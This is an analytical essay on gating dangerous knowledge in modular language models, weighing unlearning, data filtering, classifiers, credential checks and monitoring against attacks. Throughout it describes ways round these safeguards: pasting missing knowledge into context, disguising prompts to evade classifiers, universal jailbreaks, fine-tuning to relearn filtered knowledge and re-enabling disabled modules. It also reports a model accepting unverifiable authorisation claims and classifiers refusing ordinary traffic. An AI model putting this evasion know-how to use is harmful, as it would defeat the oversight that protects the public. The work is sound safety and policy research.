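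But Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would also often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out how much the wrong answers mattered.

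Rodriguez and colleagues looked at one of the tasks, which began with choosing materials and a method, a step that needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which implies a 21% success rate at the practical stage. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage might have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29). Rodriguez and colleagues add that some of the others might have failed at the bench even with the right materials and method.

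Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. A current model therefore probably provides more uplift than the trial found, so a gate would have more uplift to remove. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

In the reanalysis, novices failed because they acted on confident, wrong advice, so a gate could seriously hinder them by removing a model's specialist knowledge while leaving it fluent. We don't know whether switching off a module in a 2026 model would bring back mistakes like those of 2025. The newer model might work out the right answer once it has the relevant pages.

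Users may also get better at getting useful information from models. On a test of practical virology problems, Hindustan Times reports average scores of 22% for experts and 28% for novices with models, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Those models are newer than the ones the novices used, so the gap doesn't show how much help the novices missed. But Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices with models, which suggests that the novices weren't using the models as well as they could. As users improve, s_J should rise even if the models stay the same.

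Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, dispute that laboratory inexperience offers much protection. They argue that the simplest way to misuse biology needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, missing knowledge accounts for more of the difficulty than the trial suggests, and a gate on knowledge would be more useful. The gate would be less useful if that method is also easy to read about, because O would then be low as well.

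### The outside option gets cheaper

O tends to fall over time because other models catch up. *Deep Ignorance*, citing research from 2024, puts open-weight models six to twelve months behind closed ones. This gives a rough idea of how long a gate might be useful, though the gap may have changed since then and may differ in a particular subject such as virology.

Suppose that 1,000 new players a month consider cheating in the Lisp game, with the same budgets as before, and that the gate prevents 400 cheats a month. Then somebody releases an open-weight model that writes equally good Lisp, and players can get a cheat from it in two hours. The gate prevents no cheats from that month on. In total, it will have prevented 2,400 cheats if the open model arrives after six months and 4,800 if it arrives after twelve.

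A developer can keep the gate useful by continuing to improve its model, because each new version has abilities that open models lack. At any moment, though, the gate protects only the most recent six to twelve months of progress, and it does very little for abilities that open models already have. It is most useful when a model first becomes good enough to help with something dangerous, because the delay gives governments and laboratories time to prepare.

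The outside option can be easy to use even without open models. In both biology studies, the participants could switch between models from several companies. If only one of those companies had gated its virology knowledge, they could have used another company's model. For an attacker who uses the gated company's model, O is at most the rival's J plus the effort of creating an account. A single company's gate can therefore do little about a capability that its competitors serve with weak safeguards.

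### What everyone else pays

Most people who want help with virology or Lisp don't intend to harm anyone. DeepMind notes that removing dual-use capabilities for everyone could make a model useless for legitimate researchers. It describes an alternative with two versions of the model, Model[with-X] for users who have passed a review and Model[no-X] for everyone else. The review might verify users' identities and ask them to state their intended use, and later checks might compare their queries with that stated use.

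Such a review works well for an established laboratory but less well for a student or an independent researcher. In the Lisp game, suppose that 10,000 honest players use the model for scripts. If 9,000 of them pass a 15-minute review, they spend 2,250 hours on it in total. If the other 1,000 don't get the module and each lose 8 hours working from a manual, they lose another 8,000 hours. Honest players then lose about 26 hours for each of the 400 cheats the gate prevents. If X or O falls until the gate prevents only 40, they lose about 256 hours for each.

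That drawback would be well worth accepting to prevent a harm that could kill many people, provided that the gate prevents some cases, but not to stop cheating in a game. So a gate makes the most sense for rare subjects with extreme risks and few ordinary users.

DeepMind also mentions that the developer could reduce the burden by making Model[with-X] widely available and requiring permission only when a user tries to use the sensitive capability. Most people would then never see the check. But the developer would have to recognise the attempt as it happened, and the capability would already be in the model, so this would no longer be a load-time gate.

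A gate can also remove useful knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that unlearning can make models safer but sacrifices some positive uses of the removed capabilities. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that dual-use knowledge depends too much on context to be removed selectively and reliably, and recommends treating unlearning as one component of a broader safety framework. A gate partly avoids this problem because it can give a vaccine laboratory the same virology knowledge it withholds from a stranger, so nobody has to decide whether a fact is good or bad in itself. But someone still has to decide which facts belong in the module, and Roland and colleagues accept that heavily overlapping capabilities may be impossible to separate by any method.

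### Sorting the data

To build the module, the developer also has to sort the training data, which DeepMind expects to be expensive and somewhat inaccurate. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the expense is manageable, at least for one subject. Its filter first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list and cleared the rest, more than 90% of the text, with almost no compute. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents, using less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

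Accuracy was a bigger problem. For the last stage of training, the word list alone would have removed 9.36% of the documents. Having the classifier check the flagged documents reduced this to 4.96%, so it classified almost half of them as harmless. The researchers had chosen to remove too much rather than too little.

When a harmless document is mislabeled as dangerous, filtering removes it for everyone, while gating trains the module on it, so only users without the module lose most of what it taught. Dangerous documents that the labels miss can still teach the general weights. GRAM reduces that leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

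Gating may make the model slightly worse for everyone, including people with full access. When Roland and colleagues assigned a fifth of the story data to modules, the compute ratio on the remaining topics was around 0.88, whether they used 4 modules or 20. The loss was much smaller in their experiment with virology and three other real subjects, where specialist text made up only about 1% of the data. This suggests that gating a few narrow subjects does little harm to the model's other abilities and that gating large parts of human knowledge does more, although the two experiments differed in other ways too. The developer also has to do the engineering work, which Roland and colleagues expect to be considerable in a production system.

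### Is withholding ever worse?

According to the forum reply about GRAM, withholding knowledge is never less safe than building it in. The earlier inequality shows that this is true of the effort an attacker needs.

The gate could still make the world less safe. Some people who lose access would have used it for protection, such as a hospital scientist who is investigating an outbreak but hasn't yet passed the review. If O is only slightly higher than J, the gate may also lead an attacker to download an open model and work unobserved instead of using a hosted one, where the developer might have noticed them. And a developer who trusts the gate too much might relax other safeguards.

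The claim is even weaker outside safety. The gate hurts honest users, makes the general model slightly worse and takes engineering work, even if it also makes attacks harder. When X or O is close to J, the gate has these drawbacks and hardly any benefit, so withholding the knowledge is worse than building it into the model.

The comparison changes if the developer would never have released the ungated model. Roland and colleagues start from a developer's choice between accepting the risk of misuse and withholding the model, which gives up its benefits. A developer who would otherwise have removed the model's virology capabilities for everyone can use a gate to restore them for vetted laboratories. Honest users then benefit from the gate, but the new access creates a safety risk because a vetted account can be stolen or misused.

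## Which other safeguards make a gate more valuable on a hosted model?

The sceptics' fourth premise is that no other safeguard catches or slows down people who get around the gate through context. The developer of a hosted model can add such a safeguard. With the gate in place, the missing knowledge has to arrive in a prompt, an uploaded file or a retrieved page, and the developer can inspect all of these because they pass through its servers.

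How much the developer can learn from inspecting a user's prompts depends on how much text the knowledge takes up. An uploaded Lisp manual is easy to notice, but a user can state a single fact in a sentence of their own. Inspection is therefore weakest for single facts, which context also restores most easily, and more useful for broad skills that take a lot of text to replace. Roland and colleagues encourage others to study how methods like theirs fit with "organizational and policy-level safeguards". Until someone tests a gate together with other safeguards, the case for combining them rests on arithmetic and on results for each safeguard alone.

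### Checking who gets the module

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might ask about viral surface proteins in identical words. Safety systems that guess the user's purpose from the conversation rely on information the user can make up. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking credentials instead. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and the developer would decide what check, if any, each category needs. In the paper's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge needs no check, gene-editing protocols need proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.

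Wybitul would check credentials when the model produces an answer in a restricted category. A load-time gate can check them before the conversation starts, so a user can't talk the model into unlocking the module. Models can be persuaded this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5 does.

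Credential checks reduce the number of people who need to supply missing knowledge through context, though they don't make doing so any harder. Vetted virologists who have the module no longer need to paste in papers, so the developer can look more closely at the smaller group of people who still do.

Wybitul puts the cost of verifying a user through existing identity services at under $2, paid once, and estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every pathogen-related question would affect only 0.85% of queries. Honest users whose questions would otherwise be refused can only gain from the option to verify. But linking real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Verification can also shut out researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates, and Wybitul suggests manual approval for them.

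A thief who takes over a vetted account gets the module and doesn't need to substitute context for it, so the developer has to monitor accounts with the module too.

### Limiting what the model can fetch

A gated model with a search tool may be able to do much of the workaround itself, as the ungated models of Belcak and colleagues did with long documents. A developer can remove this help by blocking the search tool from returning specialist material on the gated subject to users without the module. Those users then have to find and choose the documents themselves, which is the part of the workaround that takes the most skilled time.

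This works best for private text, as does the restricted database that *Deep Ignorance* proposes, because users can find published material elsewhere and upload it. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer can also give the agent a search tool that the developer doesn't control, so the developer sees the results only when they arrive in the context.

Blocking searches completely also deprives the developer of evidence about what users are after. Users often state this in a few words when they search, whereas a 200-page upload may not reveal it. The developer can keep this evidence by leaving the search tool available and filtering the results.

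### Classifiers on prompts and answers

If a user tries to get around a gate by putting the missing material in the prompt, classifiers can act both when the material arrives and when the model starts to use it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with an input classifier that checks the prompt and an output classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it. Both learn from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written account of what the model may and may not help with. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased compute by 23%.

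Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, found that attackers could beat this design by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This should also help against context substitution, because a classifier can't judge an answer such as "use the second method, with the values from the table" without seeing the pasted document.

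The exchange classifier used more compute, so a later design screened all traffic with a classifier that needed little compute and sent only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no compute and passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

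Cunningham and colleagues compared the versions by inviting people to attack them and tallying the high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Compute compared with the older design | Ordinary traffic refused |
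|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

(The first row is a newer implementation of the 2025 design, which is why its refusal rate is below 0.38%.)

The saving in compute is large and removes one of the main objections to screening everything. The gain in robustness from the last step is less certain. At the rate in the third row, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. Skilled attackers outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks (ones that work on most questions in a subject) for the version in the third row, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

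These tests don't show how well probes would catch context substitution. On a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe missed only about 1.4% of the attacks, but Cunningham and colleagues had cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. A user who replaces a module with context may paste in ten times as much, most of it harmless. The attackers were also trying to extract what the model already knew rather than teach it something it lacked.

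Evading a classifier can make the model worse at the task, which matters more when the model already lacks knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions under two disguises of the kind attackers had used. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. If a gated model with a manual got 60% of steps right, and the milder disguise lowered its accuracy by the same proportion, it would get about 40% right. That proportion might not hold for a gated model, but an attacker has a harder task if they must hide the material from a classifier and also get the model to learn from it.

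### Should the monitor have the module?

Developers often use a classifier that is weaker than the model it guards, because a strong one would slow down every answer. Wybitul notes that attackers can exploit this gap by writing text that the model can interpret but the classifier can't. A developer can use a gate to narrow the gap by running the classifier with the virology module on and the guarded model with it off, so that the classifier has more knowledge of virology than the model.

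Gates may interfere more with probes, because a probe depends on the guarded model's internal activity. If switching off the virology module makes virology papers look less distinctive inside the model, the probe may miss them. A model with four modules has sixteen configurations, and the developer would have to check the probe in each one it offers.

Wybitul also suggests using modules as alarms. The model would activate its virology module whenever it needed the knowledge, and a separate system would then check the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module from activating would lose the knowledge inside it. Context substitution undermines this safeguard, since the model might answer from a pasted paper without activating the module. The method is also still theoretical, and it wouldn't work with a load-time gate, because the module is off from the start and can't activate.

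### Repeated attempts on one account

A gate raises the number of attempts an attacker needs because a model working from pasted material fails more often. A monitor makes each attempt risky. If the developer detects each attempt with probability d and closes the account at the first detection, an attacker who needs n attempts escapes with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being detected, an attacker who needs 3 attempts escapes detection 73% of the time, and one who needs 20 attempts escapes 12% of the time. The table shows the same comparison for other detection rates. The last column shows the gate's contribution if it raises the number of attempts from 3 to 20.

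| Chance of detection per attempt | Escape with 3 attempts | Escape with 20 attempts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 1% | 97% | 82% | 15 points |
| 10% | 73% | 12% | 61 points |
| 30% | 34% | 0.1% | 34 points |
| 50% | 12.5% | almost 0% | 12.5 points |

Without any monitoring, the extra attempts carry no risk of detection. If monitoring is very good, most attackers lose their account within 3 attempts, so the gate adds little. The difference is largest at a detection rate of about 10%, so the example with 73% and 12% is close to the best case for the gate.

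It is also flattering because it fixes the number of attempts in advance. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that a detected attempt yields nothing. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the developer detects them is

p(1 − d) / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

An attacker who needs 3 attempts on average then succeeds 75% of the time, and one who needs 20 on average succeeds 31% of the time. The gate still more than halves the success rate, but a fair number of attackers succeed early by chance.

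Closing an account only matters if the attacker can't easily open another. Attackers keep their files and notes, so they can carry on where they stopped. If 10% of attempts are detected, an attacker loses two accounts on average over 20 attempts, which is trivial if an account takes a minute to create. A check that applies only to people who request the module doesn't help, because someone who relies on context uses an ordinary account. The developer needs a way to recognise people who return under a new account, such as requiring proof of identity for all accounts or comparing uploads across accounts.

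A provider can look for patterns across conversations only if it keeps them. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic retains data from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the predecessors of the 5.1 models, for 30 days to detect novel attacks and reduce false alarms. For earlier models such as Opus and Sonnet, paying customers could opt out of retention, an option that regulated industries require. Retention also helps against a user who splits a dangerous question into mundane ones, since each may look innocent until someone reads them together. But a 30-day window partly misses slow projects. If every attempt ends with a 28-day concrete test, the window never holds more than two of them.

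### When safeguards share a blind spot

Suppose that two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss the same attack 1% of the time. If they have the same blind spot, both miss it 10% of the time, and the second safeguard adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

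Even a moderate correlation greatly increases the share of attacks that both safeguards miss. With m at 10% and ρ at 0.3, that share is 3.7%, compared with 1% under independence.

Cunningham and colleagues offer some evidence on how to reduce this problem. On attempted jailbreaks, their probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe was trained on the same kind of data. Two safeguards therefore seem to work better together when they use different inputs, such as the model's internal activity and the text itself, than when both use the same text. Credentials and gates differ even more from a text classifier, because neither depends on the prompt's content.

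The same problem affects repeated attempts. The formula (1 − d)ⁿ assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being detected. But a 10% detection rate could mean that the monitor always detects one attacker in ten and never detects the other nine, for instance because they use material it wasn't trained on. The chance of escaping detection over twenty attempts is then 90% instead of 12%. It is also 90% over three attempts, so additional attempts don't make detection more likely. Real monitors presumably fall somewhere in between, and a developer who wants to count the extra attempts as a benefit should measure whether the chance of detection rises with each one.

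### Why most alarms are false

Attackers are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags honest people. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and that a classifier detects 90% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Out of a million conversations, it flags 9 of the 10 malicious ones and about 1,000 honest ones. The share of correct flags is

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

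Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, half the false-alarm rate in this example. At that rate, a million conversations would produce 500 flags, of which at most 10 could be correct.

This makes it hard to close accounts at the first flag, as the calculation of escape rates assumed. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of losing their account within the year. Waiting for a second flag cuts an honest user's chance of losing the account over 20 conversations from 2% to 0.02%. It also lets more attackers through. An attacker who needs 3 attempts now escapes 97% of the time, and one who needs 20 escapes 39% of the time. The gate still accounts for a difference of 58 percentage points, almost as much as before.

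False alarms affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Honest researchers also upload the same papers as attackers, so a virology student may trigger a flag every week. A second flag is therefore little evidence that such a user is an attacker.

Credentials help more. If 800 of the 1,000 false alarms come from researchers who qualify for the virology module, and the developer stops flagging their virology questions, the share of flags that are correct rises from 0.9% to about 4%. That is still low, but a review team would read only about 23 flagged conversations for each real case instead of 112.

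The developer can also respond to a flag with something milder than closing the account. Wybitul suggests refusing clear cases, allowing borderline ones with extra logging, and tightening the restrictions after repeated violations. Rauba and colleagues describe a similar arrangement with three parts. A monitor turns each request x into signals s(x), an allocator applies a rule φ to them, and an enforcer sets the model to the resulting privilege level:

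g = φ(s(x))

The rule can depend on the user's role as well as the request. Under this scheme, a suspicious account would lose only some of the model's abilities. The privilege level can change with every request, which a load-time gate doesn't allow, but a developer could apply the same rule once per session.

### Should a gated model be able to use what it reads?

The safeguards described so far act on people, documents and answers. A developer can also change how well the model uses a document in its prompt, as circuit breaking did in the open-book test.

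Some unlearning methods accidentally make a model worse at using the removed facts when they appear in the prompt. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) taught two small models facts about invented authors, applied six unlearning methods to remove some of the facts, and then put the removed facts back in the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at using them. On Gemma-2B-IT, the drop ranged from 15.5% to 100%. In one case, the prompt included a passage saying that an author drew on his childhood in Kuwait City, and the question asked how he worked Kuwait into his writing. After unlearning with RMU, the method whose effects were reversed fastest in the biology experiment of Shilov and colleagues, the model answered with a string of repeated syllables.

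Peng and colleagues consider this a defect. They have in mind material such as copyrighted chapters or personal records, which a developer may have to remove from the weights although users may legitimately paste it in. Their remedy, context-aware unlearning, adds a third term to the quantity that training minimises:

J = −λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + λ_c C

Training increases L_f, the model's error on the material to forget, and keeps down L_r, its error on everything else. The new term, C, measures how much the model's answers differ from the original model's when the prompt contains the removed passage. The three λs weight these terms.

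The remedy raised the average score across three unlearning methods for questions with the passage in the prompt from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 on Gemma-2B-IT, and from 0.62 to 0.97 on the larger Qwen3-8B. Scores without the passage changed by only 0.02 or 0.03, so the models had still forgotten roughly as much as before.

Opponents of gates can cite this to show that a model's knowledge of a subject and its ability to read about it are almost completely separable. It also lets developers choose whether to keep the reading ability. A company that gates its internal Lisp library would want to keep it, because staff without access to the module may paste in a file they are allowed to see. A developer worried about virology might prefer a model that reads virology badly when the module is off. GRAM leaves reading intact, so that developer would have to add the impairment separately.

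Unlike monitoring, impaired reading still works when the classifier misses the document. But it hinders honest users, as circuit breaking does. Peng and colleagues tested unlearning with ordinary questions about fictional people, so their results don't show that it would hold up against a determined attacker. A model that produces gibberish when given a passage in its original wording might respond coherently to a paraphrase.

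### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic already combines credentials, classifiers and data retention, but it does not gate the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the public, with safeguards that block risky requests in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users.

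For cybersecurity, a probe screens all traffic on Fable 5.1, and a separate classifier helps decide whether to block what the probe flags. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, instead of being refused outright. Because the classifiers fired consistently in every cyber test, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

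The older model is much weaker there. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in a browser component, iTnews reports that Opus 4.8 scored 5.56 and Mythos 5 scored 10.75, out of 16 possible steps. Mythos 5.1 reached 11.80 in Anthropic's tests. So when a classifier misses a request to Fable 5.1, the request reaches a much more capable model. Anthropic says getting past these safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

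If a load-time gate kept the cybersecurity module out of the public version, an attacker who got past the classifier would still have to supply the missing specialist knowledge in prompts that the classifier also screens. The gate and the classifier therefore complement each other, provided that developers can separate cybersecurity knowledge from ordinary programming skill. That is doubtful, because the two overlap so much.

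Classifiers can distinguish between some tasks that a module probably can't separate. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often search compiled programs. Both tasks use much of the same knowledge, so a gate that removed one would probably damage the other.

Other safeguards can also grant access by subject. Anthropic relaxes Mythos 5.1's life-science safeguards through one verification programme and will relax its cyber safeguards through another "in the near future". A vetted biology laboratory can therefore get help with virology without also getting help with hacking. A gate would also make the withheld knowledge absent from the model.

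It could also make false alarms less disruptive. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which introduced the earlier pair in June, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The company expects fewer false alarms from Fable 5.1 but has accepted some in exchange for a wider safety margin. The blogger paddo reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfere with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

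Those users get an older model for the whole request. With a modular model, the developer could instead answer a flagged request with the same model and turn off only the cybersecurity module. Someone whose harmless programming task triggered the classifier would then keep most of the newer model's ability. The developer would have to switch modules during a session, which GRAM allows, so the gate would no longer be purely load-time.

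Vetting also limits who benefits, whether it is paired with a gate or with classifiers. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic currently offers Mythos 5.1 only to certain organisations in the United States. A hospital laboratory elsewhere has to use Fable 5.1, whose classifiers may block its work. Under a gate, it would have to do without the module. It would then turn to context substitution for legitimate reasons, and its uploads would set off some of the alarms.

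## Does the gate help once the weights can be downloaded?

Most of the safeguards that help on a hosted model stop working once people can download it. Someone who runs the model on their own computer has no account for the developer to close, and no classifier checks the manual they paste in. The developer also can't do the monitoring that the forum reply about Roland and colleagues' work relies on.

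The developer also can't correct mistakes in copies that people have already downloaded. If a hosted model turns out to retain too much virology knowledge with its module off, the developer can fix the gate or withdraw the model. Downloaded copies stay in use, and the only protection left is whatever the developer did to the weights before release.

### Deleting a module or shipping it switched off

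A user of a hosted model can't tell whether the developer has switched the Lisp module off or removed its weights. The difference matters once the model can be downloaded, because anyone with the file can switch a disabled module back on. When Roland and colleagues raised a module's multiplier from zero to one, the model's performance on that module's subject returned to about the level of an ordinary model, without retraining. So for an open-weight model, only deleting the module before release counts as a gate.

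After deletion, a vetted laboratory downloads the same reduced model as everyone else. The developer could still serve the full version from its own servers or send the missing module to the laboratory. But a module is a small file, and the virology module in the 800-million-parameter model would take up about 98 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. Each layer adds the module's output to the core's, so a single leaked module should work with every downloaded copy of the same core and could undo the deletion for everyone.

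### Retraining a model that never learned the subject

People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model on the missing subject. GRAM's test of this used only half a million tokens, so the best evidence comes from research on data filtering, which GRAM imitates.

*Deep Ignorance* attacked each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models four times by fine-tuning it on a collection of 24,453 biology papers about the filtered topics. Two of the runs updated all the weights, and the other two trained LoRA adapters. Each run went through the collection twice, which came to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The test favoured the attacker because the collection included papers used to write the benchmark's questions.

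According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, every model improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one. A model protected only by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of fine-tuning. The paper concludes that filtering resisted tampering more than ten times as well as existing safeguards that developers add after training. Adding circuit breaking to filtering gave little or no extra resistance to fine-tuning.

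The standard for success was modest, though. The researchers counted a model as tamper-resistant if its performance stayed below the unfiltered model's, so one that regained most of the lost knowledge would still pass. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data, but they hope it is enough against people who have little.

Filtering did best when the fine-tuning had nothing to do with biology. After the same amount of training on Wikipedia text, the filtered models gained no knowledge of the forbidden topics, whereas circuit breaking soon stopped working. People often fine-tune open models for innocent reasons, and a company that adapts a model to its own documents could disable a circuit breaker by accident. The same fine-tuning wouldn't teach a filtered model the missing material.

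An attacker with the weights can also interfere directly with the model's internal activity. The researchers tuned such a disturbance on 32 questions and tested it on others. It worked surprisingly well against filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not in the stricter format where the model can't compare the options. They suspect the models learned tricks for choosing between answers, since the disturbance couldn't supply missing facts.

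The researchers also tried to make retraining harder by teaching a filtered model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but it often raised scores on the forbidden topics, perhaps because the model became familiar with the vocabulary.

These attacks were longer than any in the ten earlier papers the researchers compared, where the longest ran for 3,000 steps. But even when an attack fails, a better one might succeed. Enough training also eventually overcomes a model's resistance. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a much smaller filtered model caught up with an ordinary one after training on 92 million tokens of biology text.

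The *Deep Ignorance* attack used about 300 times as much distinct text as GRAM's own test, and nobody has attacked a model with a deleted GRAM module on that scale. GRAM also lets some specialist knowledge into the general weights, which might make the deleted knowledge easier to relearn.

### The price of computing and the price of data

The attack took 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Training one of the models from scratch took about 15,600 processor-hours on H100s, a closely related processor, so the attack used roughly 0.2% as much processor time.

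The researchers doubt that a budget of this size is much of an obstacle. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. If filtering only made the attack take longer, a competent attacker would wait.

The researchers think good training data may be harder to get. WMDP, the project that produced both the benchmark and the collection of papers, reportedly cost more than $200,000. That figure also covers the exam questions and material on other subjects, so it overstates what an attacker would have to spend on biology papers. The researchers guess that a suitable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need significant expert input. They add that WMDP is a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, which might take much more expertise to assemble.

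This argument is plausible but untested. The researchers acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset relates to the damage it can do. A rough collection might be almost as effective as one compiled by experts. The papers in the WMDP collection are already published, so the work is in choosing them, and that is getting easier. A classifier that helps a developer remove Lisp code from a web archive can also find that code for someone who wants to train on it. The researchers chose not to release the text their filter removed.

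### Context and retraining compared

Someone with a downloaded model can restore a deleted capability through context or retraining. The table compares the two, assuming, as before, that a 200,000-token file costs $1,000 to assemble.

| | Context | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost | About $1,000 for each file | Perhaps tens of thousands of dollars for data, and about $100 for computing |
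| Extra cost per question | Processing the file, or the relevant part of it | Almost none |
| Data needed | Between one page and a few hundred | About 150 million tokens of distinct text in *Deep Ignorance*, which restored only part of the knowledge |
| What the model regains | What it can work out from the file | Some knowledge of the whole subject |

Whether context files or retraining would suit an attacker better depends mainly on how many different tasks they have. If a training collection costs $50,000, the same money would pay for 50 context files at $1,000 each. An attacker with three tasks would spend $3,000 on files, while one who wanted help across a whole field might prefer to retrain. If a suitable collection is already available, retraining costs about $100 and is attractive even for a few tasks.

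A retrained model is also easy to share, so only one person has to collect the data and run the training. Split among 10,000 people, a total cost of $50,100 comes to about $5 each. People who download the model don't need to find documents, manage a long prompt or know how to train a model, but they may still be unable to recognise a wrong answer.

The same material can be used for context and for retraining, so the two routes should not be counted as separate obstacles. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its models on the WMDP papers and also took the abstracts for its open-book test from them. Someone who has paid $50,000 for such a collection can try context first and then retrain for another $100, or combine the two. The combination defeated every defence in the paper.

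Suppose 10% of attackers can get the material they need for each route. If the chances are independent, 19% have at least one route and 1% have both. If both routes need the same material, 10% have both and the rest have neither. Fewer attackers have a route in the second case, but a safeguard that blocks only one route won't stop any of them.

A collection large enough to retrain a model almost certainly contains pages that would be useful in a prompt. People who have found very little, such as one good manual, can't retrain the model but can still put what they have in its context.

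### The argument over open releases

This technical question became part of a political dispute in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the letter's signatories. Axios describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that didn't sign.

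Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worries about misuse because guardrails are very hard to apply to open models, developers can't easily monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. But he thinks banning American businesses from using open models wouldn't help, because those who misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

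Amodei instead wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He mentions the modular training research by AE Studio and Anthropic as one method that may make open models safer, but he doesn't propose requiring developers to use it. The tests would determine whether a model's risks have been reduced enough.

AE Studio, which developed GRAM and so has an interest in its success, goes much further. Its newsletter summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Judd Rosenblatt, who co-wrote the GRAM paper, calls for the United States to build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove the dangerous capabilities before release. The newsletter says removal "held even when attackers tried to train it back in", but Roland and colleagues claim this only for an attacker with little data.

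In a more cautious version of the proposal, a developer could publish the core and keep the most sensitive modules on its own servers. This would fit the tiered system in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which recommends basing a release's openness on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. Before release, the core would have to pass tests in which testers retrained it and pasted in documents, since users could do both.

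### What advocates of open weights reply

In the open letter, Microsoft and the other signatories concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders still need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They also argue that outside researchers can find flaws more easily in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

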